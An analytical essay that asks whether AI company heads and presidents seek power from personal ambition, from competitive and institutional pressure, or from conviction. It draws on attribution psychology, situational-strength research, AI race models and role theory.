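# Is it ambition or the job? Personal motive and situational pressure in leaders' pursuit of power

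## The conduct to be explained and the possible causes

The heads of companies and of states often gather control, race their rivals and court governments. People usually attribute this conduct to the leader's own wish for power, the demands of the job and of competition, or a sincere belief that the power would be unsafe in anyone else's hands. Which explanation is right has become a pressing question in artificial intelligence (AI), where a few people run the companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer system that could outdo humans at almost anything.

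*The AGI Chronicles* (Roose, 2026) recounts that race, drawing on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a column for the news outlet Axios, condenses the book and Roose's interviews about it into portraits of the three companies' leaders, each with a line on how to understand him.

In VandeHei's account, Dario Amodei of Anthropic looks to the history of the atomic bomb for guidance. He used to give every new employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, and he has compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, urged colleagues to keep it secret, drafted the Einstein letter that led President Roosevelt to launch the Manhattan Project, and then fought to restrain the bomb's use. VandeHei thinks Amodei believes he must get there before the reckless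 do, but admits he cannot tell whether "the reckless" means China or Sam Altman.

VandeHei portrays Altman, who heads OpenAI, as a salesman with an unshakable faith in scaling, which means improving AI models by making them larger and training them with more data and computing power. He thinks Altman wants the biggest and the fastest almost regardless of the consequences, and calls his purpose a mystery. As evidence, he cites the money Altman has raised, the speed of OpenAI's growth, and a complaint he attributes to countless former colleagues that Altman tells different people different things.

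Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had expected scientists and global leaders to govern the laboratory that built modern AI, and to show the public the results only after solving the big problems. He also doubted that scaling would work. In VandeHei's reading, events forced Hassabis, a scientist, into a race he did not want.

All three men race, and VandeHei gives a different cause for each. His portraits are weak evidence about the men themselves, since they are one journalist's summary of another's interpretation. Two broadcasters' headlines about the same book show how much depends on the interpreter. Here & Now's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds driving the AI race* (2026) emphasized personal quarrels, while NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026), a month later, emphasized something close to faith.

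### Control, racing and courtship

Gathering control means bringing decisions, money or people under one's own authority. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary, reports that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, demanded majority control in 2017 during talks about turning the nonprofit into a business. His colleague Ilya Sutskever objected that concentrating control risked an "AGI dictatorship". A head of state gathers control by intervening in institutions that the office does not normally run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that President Trump intervened in November 2026 to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mowshowitz attributes the intervention to a steep fall in the market, which is a situational explanation.

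Racing means trying to reach a capability before a rival does. In business, Hassabis raced ahead on a course he had doubts about. Among heads of state, Roosevelt backed the Manhattan Project because he feared that Nazi Germany would build the bomb first.

A leader courts a government by offering it something it wants, such as access, advice or the product itself. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*, people at OpenAI quarrelled early on over whether the company might one day sell AGI to governments, or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei, who then worked there, found the idea unacceptable. Presidents court other governments in the same way. Richard Nixon flew to Beijing in 1972 to win over a state that Washington did not recognise, partly to gain leverage over the Soviet Union.

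### Wanting power and wanting what it brings

A disposition is a lasting feature of a person, such as a motive, trait or value, that shapes conduct across settings. A situation consists of the pressures, rewards and expectations that would act on anyone in the same position. A leader's role is the part of the situation made up of the expectations that come with the post, whoever holds it. For example, shareholders expect a chief executive to enlarge the company, and citizens expect a president to defend the country. A power motive is a disposition, a wish for power that would persist even if the situation stopped rewarding it.

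Most people who seek power want it at least partly for something else, such as a fortune, a cure or a safer technology. Suppose a company head says she wants control of a technology to keep it safe, and then a public body she trusts takes over that task. If she wanted control only for safety, her wish for it should fade. If she keeps fighting for it, either she wants control for its own sake or she has some other incentive, such as rewards from her investors. It is rare for a leader's stated reason for seeking power to disappear this clearly. As long as power remains useful to a cause, someone who wants it for that cause will act much like someone who wants it for its own sake.

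Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, offered a way to describe the pursuit of power without settling the motive. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024), he called a group "structurally power-seeking" if it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power. He added that the term does not imply that anyone is selfish or power-hungry, or that the strategy is a mistake. His main subject was the AI safety community, the loose network of people trying to prevent AI disasters. His examples included raising a lot of money, gaining influence within governments and corporations, trying to control how AI systems acquire their values, withholding research, and favouring people who share the community's worries for jobs and grants. He wrote that big companies, especially AGI companies, also fit the description. One reader complained that the post did not address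 OpenAI's own ambitions, which is a fair criticism of its emphasis but does not undermine the definition.

This report uses Ngo's structural definition of power-seeking conduct, which covers any action that significantly raises a person's or organisation's power, whatever the reason for it. Ngo also explained that wary outsiders often judge only by who ends up with more power, because stated motives are hard to trust when they lead to the same outcomes as self-interest, and because people often invent justifications after the fact. Sutskever's reported objection to Musk was similar, in that it concerned the danger of concentrated control and did not depend on any opinion of Musk's character. The drawback of judging by effects alone is that an honest steward and a schemer come under the same suspicion.

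Ngo thought that good intentions can themselves produce much of this conduct. Someone who reasons backwards from a desired outcome will see power as an obvious way to reach it. And someone who feels personally responsible for *ensuring* that things go well will be drawn towards controlling other people, in case they are unreasonable enough to spoil the plan.

The founding of Anthropic is a good place to try these distinctions. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020. They left over concerns about safety, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Greek outlet To Vima carried, but also after jockeying over power and credit. The Decoder, summarising the work of Altman's biographer Keach Hagey, finds plenty of evidence for the safety explanation and adds personal slights and power struggles, especially between Amodei and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders.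 eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* supplies the most concrete detail: Amodei offered to stay if he could report directly to the board and never work with Brockman again, and OpenAI refused both conditions. (The three accounts seem to rest on the same reporting, so their agreement counts for less than it might.)

A direct line to the board would have increased Amodei's power, so asking for one was power-seeking in the structural sense. A man with a power motive would have asked for it, but so would a man who wanted to protect safety work from managers he distrusted, and quite possibly so would any senior employee in the middle of a feud.

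### How observers assign causes

The study of such judgements began with the psychologist Fritz Heider. In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), he described how ordinary people explain one another's behaviour. He sorted their explanations into internal ones, which cite something about the person, and external ones, which cite the task, other people or luck. Psychologists call an observer's view of what caused someone's conduct an attribution. Heider thought internal and external explanations could both be right. He explained a person's success by their ability and effort as well as by the difficulty of the task.

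Harold Kelley, who built on Heider's work, said a careful observer would check whether other people act the same way in this position, whether this person acts the same way in other positions, and whether the person keeps doing it. If every head of an AI company courts governments, that suggests the cause is not character. But if one of them also sought control in every earlier job, that is evidence for character in that person's case.

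Observers of a chief executive seldom have the information needed for these comparisons. They see the person more clearly than the situation, so they focus on the person. They therefore tend to infer a disposition that matches the conduct even when the situation would explain it, which psychologists call correspondence bias or the fundamental attribution error. Experiments can test how large this bias is and whether it misleads people about leaders.

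### Strong and weak situations

Whether a situation would explain an act depends on how strongly it pushes everyone in it towards the same conduct, a property called situational strength. The idea gained ground after the psychologist Walter Mischel criticised research on personality traits in 1968 for neglecting circumstances. In Mischel's later account, a situation is strong when it gives people cues that they all interpret alike, makes clear what behaviour is appropriate, gives them the skills to carry it out, and rewards them adequately for doing so.

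Dalal, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *Dissecting Situational Strength*, a report for the US Army, use traffic lights to illustrate. At a red light nearly everyone stops, the daring along with the cautious, so an observer who watches a driver stop learns almost nothing about that driver. A yellow light is a weaker situation. Daring drivers speed up and cautious ones brake, and the observer learns something from either. The same reasoning applies to leaders: when everyone in a post acts alike, the act is poor evidence about any of them. (A short calculation can make "poor evidence" exact.)

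Some measurements support this, mostly from ordinary jobs. Dalal and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of how well conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful and dependable, predicts performance at work. The correlation was 0.09 in occupations with very strong situations, such as operating nuclear equipment or driving a subway train, and 0.24 in those with very weak ones, such as writing poetry or curating a museum. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in performance associated with the trait, roughly 1 per cent in the strong situations and 6 per cent in the weak ones. The correlation was higher in weak situations, as Mischel predicted, but both correlations are small and concern conscientiousness rather than a wish for power.

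Psychologists also accepted the general principle more readily than the evidence justified. Cooper and Withey (2009), in *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, examined the support for what they called a conventional wisdom, and nearly a decade later Meyer, Kelly and Bowling (2018), in *Situational Strength Theory*, found psychologists still treating it as a truism. Dalal and colleagues tested it with more than 1,600 participants from various occupations and found that personality predicted behaviour at work better once they took the strength of the situation into account.

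*A Review and Synthesis of Situational Strength in the Organizational Sciences* (Meyer, Dalal and Hermida) divides situational strength, the degree to which a situation pushes people toward the same behavior, into four facets. Running an AI company is strong on some and weak on others. Clarity is low because there are no plain instructions for building AGI. Consistency, the degree to which demands agree with one another, is probably low too, because investors, safety staff and governments want different things. Constraints vary, since a founder with a friendly board has more latitude than a president facing a hostile legislature. Consequences are enormous, which strengthens the situation. The job could therefore press every leader to keep up with rivals while leaving them wide discretion over how to do it, how much personal control to keep, and what to promise governments. Character would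 then affect these choices more than the decision to race.

That is one reason to treat "person or situation?" as a question of degree. Dalal and colleagues go further and call the question too simplistic to have any real psychological value, because the two also interact, so the same circumstances can affect different people by different amounts. They describe a study in which male-dominated teams made very aggressive decisions only when they received no feedback on the task. The aggression required both the teams' make-up and the missing feedback, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused it.

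Leaders also choose and shape their situations, which makes personal motive harder to separate from situational pressure. VandeHei writes that selling DeepMind to Google suffocated Hassabis, but the sale was a decision that helped create the pressure he now works under. If ambitious people seek out the top jobs and boards prefer them, everyone in those jobs may act alike because they are similar people, and an observer could easily mistake this selection effect for the effect of the job.

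### Three explanations and where they part

Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, asked why people would build a technology they think could destroy the world. The situational view is that competition, investors and the office itself push whoever holds the post to seek power. The dispositional view is that the conduct comes from the leader's lasting character, above all a power motive. The conviction view is that leaders seek control because they sincerely believe rivals would misuse it.

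VandeHei's description of Hassabis fits the situational view, and his description of Amodei fits the conviction view. Altman is harder to place, because a drive for scale almost whatever the consequences sounds like a disposition but is not necessarily a wish for power. VandeHei says he does not know what the drive is for.

The explanations differ on what would happen if someone else took over. If the situation causes the conduct, a successor would soon behave much as the predecessor did. If a power motive causes it, the conduct would end when the leader left, unless the selection process produced a successor with the same motive. If a conviction causes it, the outcome would depend on whether the whole organisation shared that conviction.

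They also disagree about how far to trust an observer's impression of a leader. Correspondence bias, the tendency to attribute behaviour to character even when the situation explains it, would make the dispositional view look right even where it was wrong. Behaviour that everyone in the post displays cannot settle whether the cause is ambition or the job. A costly signal might, because it is an action that someone with the other motive would lose too much by taking. Giving up control that one could have kept is the obvious example, although a leader with a sincere conviction would also lose a great deal by doing so if control passed to a rival.

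The remedies also differ by cause. If pressure from rivals drives the conduct, a rule that binds all competitors at once should let every leader ease off. A leader with a power motive would look for a way around the rule. A leader who acts from conviction might welcome it, unless the people enforcing it seemed as reckless as the rivals.

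## The case that competition and investors drive the conduct

Suppose the head of an AI company has no desire for power. She finds ministers tedious and would gladly hand the technology to a public body she trusted. But her rivals are still building. If she slows down, customers will switch to a better model, her best engineers will leave for a company with more chips, and another laboratory will develop the technology anyway. To keep up, she needs capital from investors who expect growth, computing power that she must order years ahead, and the goodwill of governments that can stop her selling. She also guards her own authority, because a nervous board might sack her halfway through. An observer would see her racing rivals, gathering control and courting governments, even though she doesn't want power.

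The force of this argument depends on how strong the pressures are and whether one company could resist them alone. Many specialists think the pressures are strong enough to be dangerous. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. For a future in which organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave competitive dynamics and dangerous AI capabilities the joint highest average severity score, 3.49 out of 5. But the experts were rating the harm a race could do, which doesn't explain why any leader takes part in one.

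### A race that needs no wish for power

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

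Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The greater the enmity, the more a team gains by finishing first rather than second.

If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount, ε, when nobody knows how capable anyone is, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this team wins, which happens one time in n when n teams are evenly matched. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and loss balance, at s = μ/(en). (If the formula gives more than 1, they take full precautions.) This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own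 choice.

If μ and enmity e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 1/2 and five choose s = 1/5, so the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Extra teams lower safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the gain from taking fewer precautions stays the same. Lower enmity reduces that gain. At e = 1/2, two teams take full precautions, but five still face a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

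Adding competitors can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than cutting corners. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams cut corners, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With e = 1/2 and μ = 5, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 3 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

In this model, a dangerous race can happen without any team wanting power. The enmity could come from commercial rivalry, since second place earns less, from a feud, or from a sincere fear of what the rival would do with the technology, which is the conviction view. A power motive would enter the model only as a higher e, so the model doesn't show whether the real racers have one.

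### Why one company's restraint achieves so little

The teams in that model choose how careful to be, while the labs in the economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) choose how fast to go. Each lab uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. More capability research brings forward the end of the "takeoff period", which runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outdoes human scientists in every field. Throughout that period there is a risk of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Going slower gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of exposure to the risk at each level.

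Two forces make the labs hurry. The first is a contest for commercial leadership, which only one lab can win. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, but the prize does not grow when everyone hurries, so a head start only moves it from one lab to another. The second is the shared risk of a catastrophe, which would wipe out every lab's stake whichever lab caused it. Each lab weighs only its own loss, which is a third of the total when there are three equal labs.

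Gan then asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole period, so removing 1 per cent means lowering that total by 0.01. If a common rule sets one pace for every lab, the threshold is the monthly loss from waiting, r, which he puts at 0.25 per cent. For a racing lab the threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much early arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to win. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the two terms are 0.75 and 7.5 per cent. A racing lab therefore refuses a month's delay unless it removes about 8.3 per cent, 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

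| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
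| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Suppose one of the three labs adopts the common-rule pace by itself. The other two slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, since each now has nearly an even chance of the prize and slightly less to gain from extra speed. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction if all three labs were bound by the limit. By Gan's formula, the lab that slowed down cuts its own chance of the prize from a third to roughly 1 per cent. A chief executive would struggle to justify that choice to investors, whatever her character.

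The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ so that the model would reproduce that half. He then worked out how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race at this speed, and found that impatience and the shared hazard alone could not account for it. He did not show that labs do race this fast. The 69 months is an output, but it rests on the same assumptions.

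The sizes of these effects depend a good deal on the inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7 per cent a month, and the gap in risk between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest then accounts for 44 per cent of the gap on average, down from 65. If takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, it lasts 84 under the common rule.

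If the probability of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because labs with so little to fear would go faster than that even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though they did not ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff. The result also depends on safety research making progress during the delay. If it made none, even a common rule would not slow the labs.

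Gan's result on publication bears most directly on motive. In his model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would voluntarily slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. He concedes that real releases would be late and incomplete. Still, the labs' goals stay the same throughout the model, and takeoff lasts almost four times as long once the incentives change.

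### Investors and the bills already signed

Gan's model leaves out shareholders and creditors, who add their own pressure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found a mismatch between spending commitments and revenue in the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The company has promised to buy computing power for years ahead, and it owes much of the money regardless of how much its customers use. Those customers mostly pay by usage, and many can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic concluded that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

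Anyone who took over Anthropic tomorrow would inherit compute bills for the next year that are slightly larger than a year's sales at the third-quarter pace. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the amount due in the year after September 2026 at $70.7 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, which is $68 billion a year at that pace.

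Anthropic is far from running out of money, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion before the listing. In November Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. It could probably afford one slow year, but several would be harder. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research.

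OpenAI looks more exposed. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, more than the company took in. A business losing that much depends on investors continuing to believe it will grow.

The legal duty to shareholders is weaker than people often assume. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". OpenAI's business took the same legal form in 2025. The law therefore leaves room for restraint, and a chief executive who said that shareholders had compelled her to race would be overstating it. Investors can still respond with their money. Axios'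 *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that the benefit status might lead some of them to discount the stock.

New shareholders cannot easily remove the leaders either. Anthropic's seven founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. But as a listed company, Anthropic now has to publish its results every quarter, so a decision to slow down would show up within months. A fall in the share price makes staff who hold shares poorer and the next round of fundraising more expensive.

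The founders' special share is power-seeking in the structural sense. Pressure from investors explains it only indirectly, because investors generally prefer to have votes. Founders might want the share as protection from investors they expect to press for speed, but they might also want it because they like being in charge.

### What companies said when they loosened their promises

Companies cite competition when they retreat from safety commitments, as we would expect if competition drives the conduct. But they would have reason to cite it whatever the true cause, so how well their statements support this explanation depends on the details.

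Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to temporarily pause training more powerful models if its scaling outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

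Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly achieve the strongest safeguards alone. As an example of the last, it cited a RAND report that calls the highest level of protection against model theft "currently not possible". All three reasons concern the company's circumstances, but none is quite the same as fear of being overtaken.

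Other statements expressed the same fear. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow development without regulators' help.

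Some evidence suggests that competition was more than an afterthought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee who defended the change, points out that the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a comparable clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies with very different leaders thus made similar exceptions, as we would expect if their situation were the cause, although one may have borrowed the idea from the other.

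A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Outsiders could have believed the policy was binding even though it had an escape clause, because a company that gains trust from a promise has little incentive to advertise the exceptions.

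Anthropic also made a stronger claim than Gan's model supports. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, the new policy includes the argument that the world could end up "less safe" if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. In each case Gan reports, one lab's restraint lowers the danger, though only slightly. A pause would generally increase the danger only if the lab that paused were safer than the labs that overtook it, and Gan treats all labs as equally safe. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on the further belief that its rivals are less safe, and a leader who holds that belief is acting partly from conviction.

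### Courting a government that can stop the sale

*The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, offers a general account of why organisations court outsiders. Their resource dependence theory starts from the fact that no organisation produces everything it needs, so whoever controls a resource it needs has power over it. That power is greatest when the resource is vital, its holder can decide freely who gets it, and nobody else can supply it. Managers will therefore attend most to the outsiders they depend on most. They may comply with demands, but they will also try to reduce the dependence, for example by finding other suppliers, merging, bringing influential outsiders onto the board or lobbying to change the rules.

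For an AI company, permission to sell is such a resource. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the president's June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Officials had wide discretion, and Anthropic could not seek permission from anyone else. After that episode, even a shy executive running an AI company would want good relations with the government. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model when the government asked.

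The theory can also explain some of the ways leaders gather control. Kahn reports that Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI for computing power. Alphabet and SpaceXAI build competing models. A company that rents essential equipment from its rivals has good reason to want more control over its supply, even if nobody there enjoys having power.

Companies do not always obey those they depend on. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, recounts Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company refused to allow every lawful military use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain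 risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" give way. The government's power gave him more to lose by refusing, and he refused anyway, so something besides dependence on the government must explain his decision. He may have acted on conviction, or on a judgement about what customers and staff would tolerate.

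### Leaders who helped to start the race

One objection is that these leaders made the situation they now cite. In Amodei's account of the split from OpenAI, quoted by Contrary Research, he and his colleagues believed that scaling had almost no limit and that the models also needed alignment, which means giving them suitable values. They started a company because they shared these beliefs and trusted one another.

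Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much danger a new entrant can add. When a third lab joins a race between two, the share of computing power each lab devotes to capability research rises from 11 to 50 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 per cent. This calculation assumes that the number of labs does not affect the danger at a given pace. When Gan instead gives every lab a fixed hazard, an extra lab still increases the total danger in the cases he calculates. A founder who enters the race to make it safer would have to reduce the danger by more than the new lab adds. That may be possible, since Gan does not account for one lab improving the others' safety practices, which Anthropic says its policy did.

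The financial pressure is also partly self-made, because Anthropic chose to sign its computing contracts before it knew what demand would be. A leader who signs such contracts creates a reason to race, both for herself and for her successor.

Something similar may be happening between countries. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a narrative in the United States that a race with China is already under way. A congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals, and President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American leaders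 who justify speed by pointing to China risk provoking the competition they describe.

The objection is good, but it applies more to starting the race than to continuing it. Once several well-funded labs exist, each faces the pressures Gan describes, including the lab whose founder made them worse. A successor to that founder who had no part in starting the lab would face them too. Competition explains much less about why anyone enters the race. Musk has said he helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and Amodei then left OpenAI to start a rival. Pressure from investors and the fear of losing customers cannot explain either decision, because neither man yet had an AI company to protect.

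## The case that the office drives the conduct

Presidents also gather power, even though they have no customers or shareholders to please. One explanation is that the office brings expectations, and sometimes dangers, that push its holder towards power, whatever that person was like before.

### How a post works on its holder

Role theory developed in the 1930s from a comparison between social life and the theatre. Its central assumption, according to the encyclopedia entry *Role Theory*, is that people in a recognised position behave predictably because they and those around them have expectations about how someone in that position should behave. The psychologist Bruce Biddle tried to bring the scattered research together in a 1979 book, but some scholars still use "role" for the position, some for the behaviour and some for the expectations.

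Daniel Katz and Robert Kahn describe how a post shapes its holder's conduct in *The Social Psychology of Organizations* (1966). The people who depend on the holder's work have views about what the holder should do, and convey them through instructions, praise, complaints and threats. The holder acts on an impression, possibly mistaken, of what these people want. These people watch the result, then press harder or ease off, and the cycle starts again.

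The people who place expectations on a leader often disagree, which role theorists call role conflict. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, whose duty was to the nonprofit's mission, dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Any chief executive who went through that would have good reason to want a friendlier board. One way to deal with contradictory demands is to gain enough control to ignore some of them. Another is to withdraw from the people making them, as Kahn's research found ordinary employees often did, but the head of a company can hardly do that.

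A role can also change what its holder believes. Seymour Lieberman surveyed more than 2,000 workers at an American appliance maker in 1951, and over the next year 23 of them became foremen and 35 became union stewards. When he surveyed them again, the foremen had grown more favourable to management and the stewards, to a lesser extent, more favourable to the union. Then a recession sent eight of the foremen back to the shop floor, and their opinions moved most of the way back. The group is tiny, but the reversal is hard to explain by character, since these were the same men.

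Rufus Miles saw something similar when he ran a branch of the US Bureau of the Budget in the late 1940s. One of his examiners, a stern critic of an agency whose spending he reviewed, took a better-paid job there. Miles correctly predicted that the man would soon be defending the agency. Miles summed up the lesson as "where you stand depends on where you sit", now known as Miles's law.

Caspar Weinberger's views on spending seem to have changed with his job. He earned the nickname "Cap the Knife" for cutting budgets under President Nixon, then fought for a huge military build-up as Ronald Reagan's defence secretary. But Reagan wanted the build-up and chose Weinberger to run it, so the change of job is not the only possible cause. There are also clear exceptions to the pattern, such as Robert McNamara, the defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, who argued for a blockade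 while the generals he worked with at the Pentagon wanted air strikes.

### Why every president wants more power

As Lewis explains in *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* (2009), Terry Moe argued in his essay "The Politicized Presidency" (1985) that all modern presidents, of either party, have incentives to get control of the bureaucracy because people hold them accountable for how the government performs. Many scholars had instead treated Nixon's and Reagan's efforts to dominate the civil service as departures from good practice.

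In Statecraft's interview *The Strongman Presidency*, Moe and his co-author William Howell describe the two main methods presidents have used to control the agencies. Centralisation moves decisions from the agencies into the White House, and politicisation puts loyal people in charge of the agencies. But a large enough White House staff becomes another bureaucracy to control, and loyalists may know less than the experts they replace. Despite these drawbacks, presidents of both parties have kept using these methods since Franklin Roosevelt.

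Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, gave a fuller account of the incentives. Most presidents want to be remembered as strong and effective leaders, and they have four or eight years to earn that reputation. The public expects them to solve far more problems than their formal powers allow. The Constitution is vague about where those powers end, so a president can act first and leave Congress and the courts to respond.

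A simple model shows what this freedom to act is worth. Suppose every possible policy lies on a scale from 0 to 10. Current policy is at 2, the middle member of Congress wants 5 and the president wants 9. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of Congress, and the member whose vote decides whether an override succeeds wants 7. If only Congress can start a change, it passes a law at 5, and the president accepts because 5 is better than 2. If the president can act alone, he moves policy to 7. Congress would like to pull it back to 5, but he vetoes the attempt, and the deciding member, who already has exactly what she wants, upholds the veto. (He cannot go all the way to 9, because two-thirds of Congress would then vote to bring policy back towards 7.)

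The president gains two points on the scale, and the model includes nothing about his personality except his policy preferences. The constitutional rules would offer the same advantage to anyone with the same preferences. However, Moe and Howell assume that presidents care a great deal about getting their way, and the model does not explain why.

Howell, in *Thinking about the Presidency*, goes further and argues that people who run for president may not start out with an appetite for power, but the office gives them a need for it. Thomas Jefferson is a good case for this view. He distrusted strong central government and doubted that the Constitution allowed him to buy territory from France, but he went ahead with the Louisiana Purchase in 1803. Moe and Howell include it in a list of unilateral presidential acts that also includes the freeing of the slaves and the desegregation of the military.

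The public seems to expect more from presidents than they can deliver. *Presidential Expectations Gap* draws on five surveys and finds that this gap lowers presidents' approval ratings and their chances of re-election. The office creates this problem but doesn't dictate the response, because presidents have as much reason to promise less as to seek more power. A chapter from Brookings (2016) describes presidents who understand their position, resist the inflated image of their power and try to lower expectations.

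Howell and Moe now think that the office explains only part of the conduct. In *The Rise of the Strongman Presidency*, they still argue that presidents of both parties seek power for the sake of their legacies, but they add a difference between the parties. Most federal agencies do work that Democrats support, so a Democratic president can achieve a good deal by letting them continue. Republicans since Reagan have wanted to cut the agencies back, and overturning an established system takes more power than preserving it. Howell and Moe accuse President Trump of defying the courts and withholding money that Congress had authorised, but they call him more an agent of these forces than their cause.

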